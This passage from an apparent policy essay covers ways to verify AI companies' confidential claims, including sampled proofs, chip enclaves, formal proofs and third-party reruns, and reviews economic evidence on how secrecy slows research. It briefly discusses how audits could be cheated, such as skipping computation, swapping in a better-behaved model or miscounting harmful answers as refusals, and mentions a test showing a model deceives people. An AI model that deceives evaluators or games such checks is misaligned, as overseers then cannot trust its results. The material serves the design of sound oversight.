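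Sampling takes less computation because it tolerates some cheating. Song acknowledges that at the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the work and still pass. That may be acceptable for catching a company that swaps in a cheaper model, since nearly every part of the computation would then be wrong. It gives less assurance against a small, deliberate change to a few important answers. Song has also demonstrated full proofs only on models much smaller than Maverick, and hasn't yet shown mathematically that the fastest version reveals nothing.

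### Enclaves that sign test results

An outsider willing to trust a chip can avoid most of this expense. Some processors have a sealed area, or enclave, where a program can run without the computer's owner being able to read or change it. These enclaves rely on hardware, unlike those run by statistical offices, which rely on staff and network rules.

To test the invented company's claim, the company and an auditor would first agree on a program and inspect its code. The chip would load the program, hash it and sign the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. After checking the signature, the company would send in its encrypted weights and the auditor would send in encrypted questions. The program would run the test and release a signed statement containing its own hash, a fingerprint of the weights and the score. The company would never see the questions, so it couldn't train the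 next model to answer them.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes this arrangement for AI safety tests but acknowledges that it still depends on trusted hardware providers. An auditor must trust that the manufacturer guards its keys, that the chip's built-in software is sound, and that nobody can infer secrets from side effects such as timing. Song adds that the method ties a company to particular chips and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

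Someone with physical access to the machine may also be able to defeat its protections. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out that Nvidia excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from what its H100 protections cover. The main worry in ordinary cloud computing may be an outside intruder, but in a safety audit the company under examination may own the building, employ the technicians and have months to work on the chip. Running the test in a neutral data centre would help, but the company would then have to let its encrypted weights leave its premises.

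Companies are still developing these systems. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes work with the security firm Pattern Labs on servers that must prove they are trustworthy before they can read encrypted data. In the design, which they published in June 2025 and called a sketch, a separate computer releases the keys only if every stage of a server's start-up matches the expected values. According to noze, in practice a company today can show an auditor only a log, and an auditor who relies on a log has to trust whoever keeps it.

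### Machine-checked proofs and two attacks on codes

Checking a mathematical claim requires no special chip. A mathematician or an AI model writes a statement and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program confirms that each step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. If an AI model proved the Riemann hypothesis, for example, others could check the proof this way while the model stayed secret.

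These proofs can be far too long for people to read. SiliconANGLE reports that when Claude translated Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into formal language, several dozen agents produced 6 billion tokens and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. A computer can check those, but someone has to check that the final formal statement matches the intended theorem. This is fairly easy for Fermat's theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2.

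A statement about security is much harder to check, because it has to define what an attacker can do and what counts as success. Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes using Claude to formalise the main theorems behind a new proof system, which relied on thirty pages of arguments that nobody had yet peer-reviewed. This gave strong evidence that the theorems followed from their stated assumptions, but Dalal didn't consider it a substitute for peer review. If a definition is wrong, the computer will still accept a valid proof, even though it proves something other than the intended claim.

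Two attacks that Anthropic published in July 2026 show how much harder some claims are to check than others. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), its Mythos Preview model found both, at a cost of about $100,000 each. The first was on HAWK, a candidate standard for digital signatures that had survived two years of expert review. At HAWK's smallest key size, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

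Anyone with the attack code can create a small HAWK key, run the code and see whether it recovers the secret. Anthropic published the code, but it could have convinced people without doing so. An outsider could post a new key and a message, and Anthropic could reply with a signature that only the key's owner should be able to make. After several replies, nobody could reasonably doubt that the attack worked, though outsiders still wouldn't know how. The demonstration would cover only small keys because larger ones remain impractical to attack, so the claim that larger keys are also weaker than expected depends on the mathematics.

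The second attack was on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The variant of AES involved scrambles a message in ten rounds, and researchers often study it with fewer rounds to learn how strong the full cipher is. Mythos reduced the work needed for the best known attack on seven rounds by a factor of 200 to 800. This improvement was calculated on paper, because neither the old attack nor the new one can be run in practice. To run the new one, the attacker would have to get the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages.

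Mythos took a week to find the AES attack, and two researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. A formal proof could confirm the arithmetic, but an expert would still have to decide whether the formal statement counted the right things, for example in how many table lookups it treated as one encryption. Anthropic gives a range of 200 to 800 for the improvement because the figure depends on how one measures running time, so two correct proofs could support different figures.

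Anthropic reports the same contrast in its later work. Mythos also found an attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of the LEA cipher. The company is much more confident in that result because the attack runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld in December 2026 would be easier to believe if the companies could answer public challenges, but a practical attack reportedly needs far more computing power.

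### A third party that reruns the analysis

Most research claims are neither theorems nor attacks that anyone can try. An older way to check them is to let one trusted outsider see the secret data and repeat the analysis. The French non-profit agency cascad does this for studies based on confidential records. In HEC Paris' *Launch of the world’s first public laboratory dedicated to certifying the reproducibility*, its co-founder Christophe Pérignon says reproducibility is low mainly because nobody systematically checks researchers' code and data, and because many researchers use data they can't share.

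Suppose an economist has studied confidential tax records through CASD, the French centre that gives researchers secure access to such data. She sends her paper and code to cascad. Once the authorities responsible for the records agree, a cascad reviewer gets access to the same data and runs her code. CASD's *Reproducibility Certification* says the goal is to test whether the tables and figures can be reproduced. Because the reviewer works in a different secure environment from the economist's, the test should also reveal whether her code depends on a file that exists only in her workspace.

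If the numbers match, cascad issues a certificate that a journal can rely on without seeing the records. According to *Certify reproducibility with confidential data* (2019), the certificate guarantees the link between the data, the code and the published results. It doesn't guarantee that the records are accurate, that the method makes sense, or that the economist didn't try twenty other analyses first. Certification also takes skilled people's time, and each study needs official permission. CASD reports more than 30 certifications since the pilot.

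A similar reviewer could check the invented AI company's claim in ways that cryptography can't. Besides rerunning the 10,000 requests, the reviewer could read some of the answers and notice if the company had counted a polite introduction followed by dangerous instructions as a refusal. The two sides would need to agree beforehand how closely the totals should match, because the wording of an AI model's answers is usually partly random. If each request had an independent 98 per cent chance of a refusal, two accurately counted runs would often differ by 20 refusals and occasionally by 40.

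Independent review would be harder to arrange than in France, where the agencies that own the records accredit the certifier and seldom care whether a particular economist's paper is right. An AI company would probably choose its own reviewer, as it does with embedded evaluators. The company should at least commit to its weights before the reviewer arrives, so that it can't swap in a better-behaved model for the visit.

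## What secrecy costs research, and what it protects

The checks described so far are worthwhile only if secrecy protects something valuable and also does real harm. Economists have measured some of the harm in other sciences. They studied cases where a war, a company or a government suddenly closed off knowledge or opened it up, and compared the researchers or inventions affected with similar ones that weren't. Nobody seems to have made such a comparison in AI, so most of the direct evidence in that field is testimony.

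### Losing access to other people's results

The First World War cut German and Austrian scientists off from British, French and American ones. Foreign journals arrived late, organisers cancelled international conferences, and Allied scientists kept up a boycott after the war. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, traced the effects through 160 leading journals. The share of citations going to recent research from the other side fell by about 85 per cent relative to citations of work from home. Citations of the other side's pre-war research didn't fall in the same way, so scientists probably left out the new work because they hadn't seen it, rather than because they refused to credit an enemy.

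Iaria and colleagues measured the effect on output by comparing fields that had relied on the best research from the other side with fields that had relied on research from home. After 1914, American biochemists, who had relied on the other side's research, saw their output of papers fall by about 30 per cent relative to that of American biologists, who had relied on research from home. The overall pattern held when the economists left out chemists, who did the most weapons work, and the scientists who had relied on foreign research didn't die at a higher rate, so weapons work and war deaths are unlikely to explain it.

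Scientists who had relied on the top 1 per cent of research lost at least twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3 per cent. If AI is similar, a company that publishes 95 routine papers but withholds its five best may damage research more than the number withheld suggests.

Genetics offers a much milder case. In 2001 the company Celera released a draft of the human genome but used contracts to restrict the use of genes that the public Human Genome Project had not yet sequenced. Academics could study these genes for free. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for the data, and anyone who wanted to sell a product had to negotiate a licence. It was common knowledge that the public project would release the same genes by 2003.

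Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, compared Celera's 1,682 genes with other genes sequenced in the same year. By 2009, Celera's genes had an average of 1.2 publications each, compared with 2.1 for the others. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests using 3 per cent of Celera's genes and 5.4 per cent of the others. This gap arose partly because the public project had targeted genes of known medical importance first. Williams therefore also followed the same genes before and after Celera's restrictions ended, and compared Celera genes that became public in 2002 with those that became public in 2003. From all three comparisons, she estimates that the restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 per cent.

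The genes released in 2003 soon attracted as many new papers each year as those released in 2002, but knowledge about them never caught up. The results fit a simple rule that an extra year of restriction permanently sets research back by a year.

Competition from Celera may have made the public project finish sooner, so Williams doesn't conclude that the company did more harm than good. Sampat and Williams (2019) later found in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* that gene patents had, on average, no important effect on follow-on research. This may be partly because a patent owner has to publish the invention, while Celera's contracts stopped people from passing its data on.

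Access can also improve suddenly. In the late 1990s the US National Institutes of Health persuaded the chemical company DuPont to relax its conditions for using laboratory mice made with two patented techniques. According to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016), academics had previously needed costly licences and had to report to DuPont every year, but afterwards they filled in a one-page form and paid a small fee.

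Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009), in *Of Mice and Academics*, compared citations to the papers that first described 130 of these mice with citations to papers on about 2,000 mice made by other methods. After a two-year adjustment period, annual citations to the newly accessible mice were 30 per cent higher than predicted from the comparison group. Most of the increase came from scientists who had not cited a particular mouse before. Citations by senior scientists in this group rose by 38 per cent, while the 13 per cent rise among earlier users could have been due to chance. In the published version, Aghion, Murray and colleagues (2016) add that easier access did not reduce the creation of new mice, as it might have done by weakening inventors' incentives.

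### Secrecy orders in the Second World War

*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) measured both what secrecy cost and what it protected. During the Second World War, the US Patent Office ordered more than 11,000 patent applicants to keep their inventions secret. The orders covered roughly one in 25 applications, including work on radar, cryptography and synthetic materials. Inventors could not appeal, and from 1941 they faced up to two years in prison for disclosure. The office lifted nearly all the remaining orders on a single day in November 1945. Gross left out the atomic bomb patents, which stayed secret.

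The secrecy orders delayed patents from 1940 and 1941 by about two and a half years, but those from 1945 hardly at all. Officials had picked important inventions, so Gross used this difference to separate the effect of secrecy from that of importance. He compared secret patents with others of the same type and year. Among firms outside the government's wartime research programme, the chance that a later patent would cite a secret patent, relative to this comparison group, was almost 15 per cent higher for patents from 1945 than for those from 1940. The gap came from citations in other people's patents, not in the inventors' own later ones, as one would expect if the 1940 patents were cited less because others couldn't read them.

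Gross found no such loss for firms inside the research programme. They could get permission to show secret inventions to trusted outsiders, especially military suppliers, and this limited sharing may have prevented much of the damage. Where there was a loss, it was mostly temporary. Inventors who filed three or four years later built less on the inventions that had stayed secret longest, but the difference then faded.

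Firms that received many secrecy orders, particularly small ones without a government contract, were more likely to stop patenting in the affected field, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Products based on secret patents were also slower to appear. About a tenth of the new chemical terms in ordinary patents appeared in DuPont's catalogues, but almost none of the terms from secret patents did in 1944 or 1946. By 1949 there was no clear difference.

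To see whether the orders worked, Gross searched other patents and Google's scanned books for words that first appeared in the titles of secret patents. Before 1945, these words appeared no more often than new words from ordinary patents. In 1945 their use jumped and stayed high. The orders therefore seem to have kept the inventions from the public, but word counts can't show whether they kept them from enemy governments, because information passed on by a spy like Klaus Fuchs would not appear in published books.

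### How far this carries over to AI

The four studies measured papers, citations and products, not errors, so they support the claim that secrecy slows research but not that it leaves more false results uncorrected. The mouse study comes closest to supporting the second claim, because newcomers from other fields are more likely to notice what a tool's usual users have overlooked.

The cases also differ from AI in ways that affect the size of the loss. The government denied the wartime inventors the patents they wanted, whereas AI companies mostly choose secrecy and profit from it, so it needn't discourage their own research. Their secrets also leak more easily than German biochemistry did after 1914, because staff move between companies, products reveal clues, and rivals are working on the same problems. The 30 per cent fall among American biochemists therefore probably overstates the loss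 to expect in AI. Celera's restrictions more closely resemble a six-month embargo on papers. If the same rule held, outsiders would stay six months behind on the subject.

There is little direct evidence that AI companies repeat each other's safety work. It is a reasonable inference from safety hoarding, but nobody outside the companies has compared two companies' unpublished studies. The clearest known case of duplication is in cryptography, where Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in widely used codes.

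Individual cases show that outsiders lack access. A referee for *Nature* never got AlphaFold 3's code, and METR had to use Anthropic's own scores for unreleased models. But no one has estimated how much research such refusals prevent. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* notes that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spent months inside their companies before release, so outsiders start late even on models they eventually get. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, people who expected companies to keep research-capable models internal were more likely to worry about outside scrutiny. One called internal use a big risk "because there's just less information". The possibility that companies would sell weaker versions and keep the full models for themselves also came up in the interviews.

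The only evidence on falling publication is testimony, mainly from current and former staff of DeepMind and OpenAI. The experts RAND consulted about compartments also gave opinions on lost productivity rather than measurements. If DeepMind said which of its papers it had held for six months, an economist could get better evidence by comparing the research that followed them with the research that followed similar papers it released immediately.

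### How long AI secrets last

Since January 2026, the best models anyone can download have been about four months behind the best closed ones on average, according to Epoch AI. Shayne Longpre, an AI policy researcher at MIT, told Fast Company Middle East that the gap was three to six months.

This gap is small given how much less some followers spend. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If closed companies also had much better methods, the gap ought to be larger. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, which gives one researcher's opinion, draws this conclusion and argues that the companies have little "secret sauce", although even developers of downloadable models hide some details, such as their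 mix of training data.

A four-month gap in performance doesn't mean secrets last four months, because a follower may have caught up by finding a different method, stealing the original, or training on the leader's answers. Fast Company Middle East mentions one group that allegedly sent Google's Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to find out how it worked. The gap also leaves out internal models, where the newest secrets are.

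*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes advances in the strongest models mainly to more computing power and only modestly to better methods, which matter much more for weaker models. Over the period studied, the computing power needed to reach some modest levels of ability fell by a factor of up to 8,000, and part of that gain came from techniques private to one developer. The paper concludes that techniques may spread more slowly than people often assume. This evidence suggests that hiding a method has less effect on who leads than on who can build a fairly good model cheaply, a group that could include criminals.

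Many methods take little compute to rediscover. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 techniques used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers with only eight H100 chips, which many university groups could afford, could have devised half of them. Among the techniques that took significant resources, the amount required doubled every year, so those techniques may stay secret longer.

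In three cases from earlier sections, outsiders took about six months to replicate GPT-2, about six months to build models similar to AlphaFold 3, and two months to match Google's quantum circuits. But the owner had announced the result in all three cases. A list like this can't include secrets that no outsider has heard of, so the typical secret may last much longer.

RAND has warned that theft or leakage of insights could compress years of AI progress. That could be true even with these short lead times, because a leak might save a close rival only a few months but save years for a government that is far behind and has plenty of chips.

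Confidential information probably spreads between companies most often when people change jobs, and this route is probably also the hardest to measure. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* say that fierce competition for engineers is one reason companies are suing rivals and former employees. Apple alleges, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*, that at least 11 more of its former employees kept or used its confidential information when they left for OpenAI. This is only Apple's claim, and the information may have nothing to do with training AI. Lawsuits also tend to concern copied files, which leave evidence that a remembered technique does not.

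### When publication helps attackers more

The economic studies treat the spread of knowledge as a benefit, but some readers want to use it to do harm. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that AI researchers took their faith in disclosure from computer security, where disclosure works unusually well. A programmer can often fix a software flaw within weeks, and automatic updates carry the fix to everyone. Attackers could probably have found the flaw anyway, so publishing it after a short warning to the maker gives them little extra help.

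Other weaknesses are much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, and the locks in every building would have had to be changed by hand. With nuclear weapons, the imbalance between what publication gives attackers and what it gives defenders is even greater, since the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

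Suppose criminals would need 12 months to discover a weakness by themselves, but publication reveals it to them at once. They can then exploit it until defenders fix it, whether that takes one month or 36. Telling only the defenders would cut the one month of exposure to zero and the 36 months to 24, provided the smaller group works as fast. A private warning therefore helps in both cases, but it can't remove the danger when the fix is slow.

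Publication matters most to people who are skilled enough to use a result but not to discover it. Code helps those who couldn't write their own, and trained weights help those who couldn't pay for the training. A researcher who publishes an idea but withholds the code and weights may therefore prevent the least capable attackers, who are also the most numerous, from using it.

Researchers often defend publication by saying that someone else would soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse because everyone can use it. They suggest asking instead which rule the whole field should follow.

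Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse will often be hard to fix because it exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals have already stolen money by faking a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and nobody can patch people's habit of recognising each other by voice. Software that detects fakes helps only partly. The developers of Grover, a model that writes false news, found that articles that got past their detector were harder to catch afterwards. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will reduce security in a significant fraction of AI cases.

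This argument is about deliberate misuse and leaves out the other benefits of open science, so it doesn't show that AI research should be secret. It also relies on analogy, and the best-known test was inconclusive, since OpenAI found no strong evidence that anyone had misused GPT-2. But it explains why the cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026 were a good candidate for secrecy, because replacing codes across the internet takes years, unlike updating an app.

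### Training tricks, dangerous biology and evidence of risk

A company may have a cheaper way to train models, a method for making a toxin, and a test showing that its model deceives people. It might call all three sensitive, but different people would gain from the disclosure of each.

| | Training trick | Dangerous biological finding | Evidence that a model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains from publication | Rivals, other researchers and eventually customers | Attackers, and specialists who build defences | Users, regulators and developers of similar models |
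| Who gains from secrecy | Mainly the company | Nearly everyone, until a defence exists | Mainly the company |
| What disclosure could fix | Usually nothing | Sometimes the danger, if a treatment or screening method is possible | Often the model, through retraining, restrictions or withdrawal |
| Reasonable treatment | A delay with a fixed end | Early warning to defenders, then tiered access | Prompt publication without working attacks |

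A short delay in publishing a training trick slows science somewhat but protects the company's reason to invest. A long delay is harder to justify, because rivals may have the trick within months while university researchers still don't. The case for secrecy is stronger if the trick would let many more people build dangerous models.

The most important question about a biological finding is whether defenders can use it. Microsoft's team could warn the DNA manufacturers, but the researchers who withheld the botulinum sequence also kept it from specialists who might have helped.

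The case for secrecy is weakest for evidence that a model is unsafe. Shevlane and Dafoe note that when harm comes from a defect in the technology rather than from an attacker, the remedy is to repair the technology. Other developers' models may have the same defect, and users can protect themselves only if they know about it.

Some of the evidence needed to assess risks to the public is also information that secrecy protects. METR's assessment of Anthropic concerned such a risk, and much of the evidence consisted of details about how Anthropic was improving its models.
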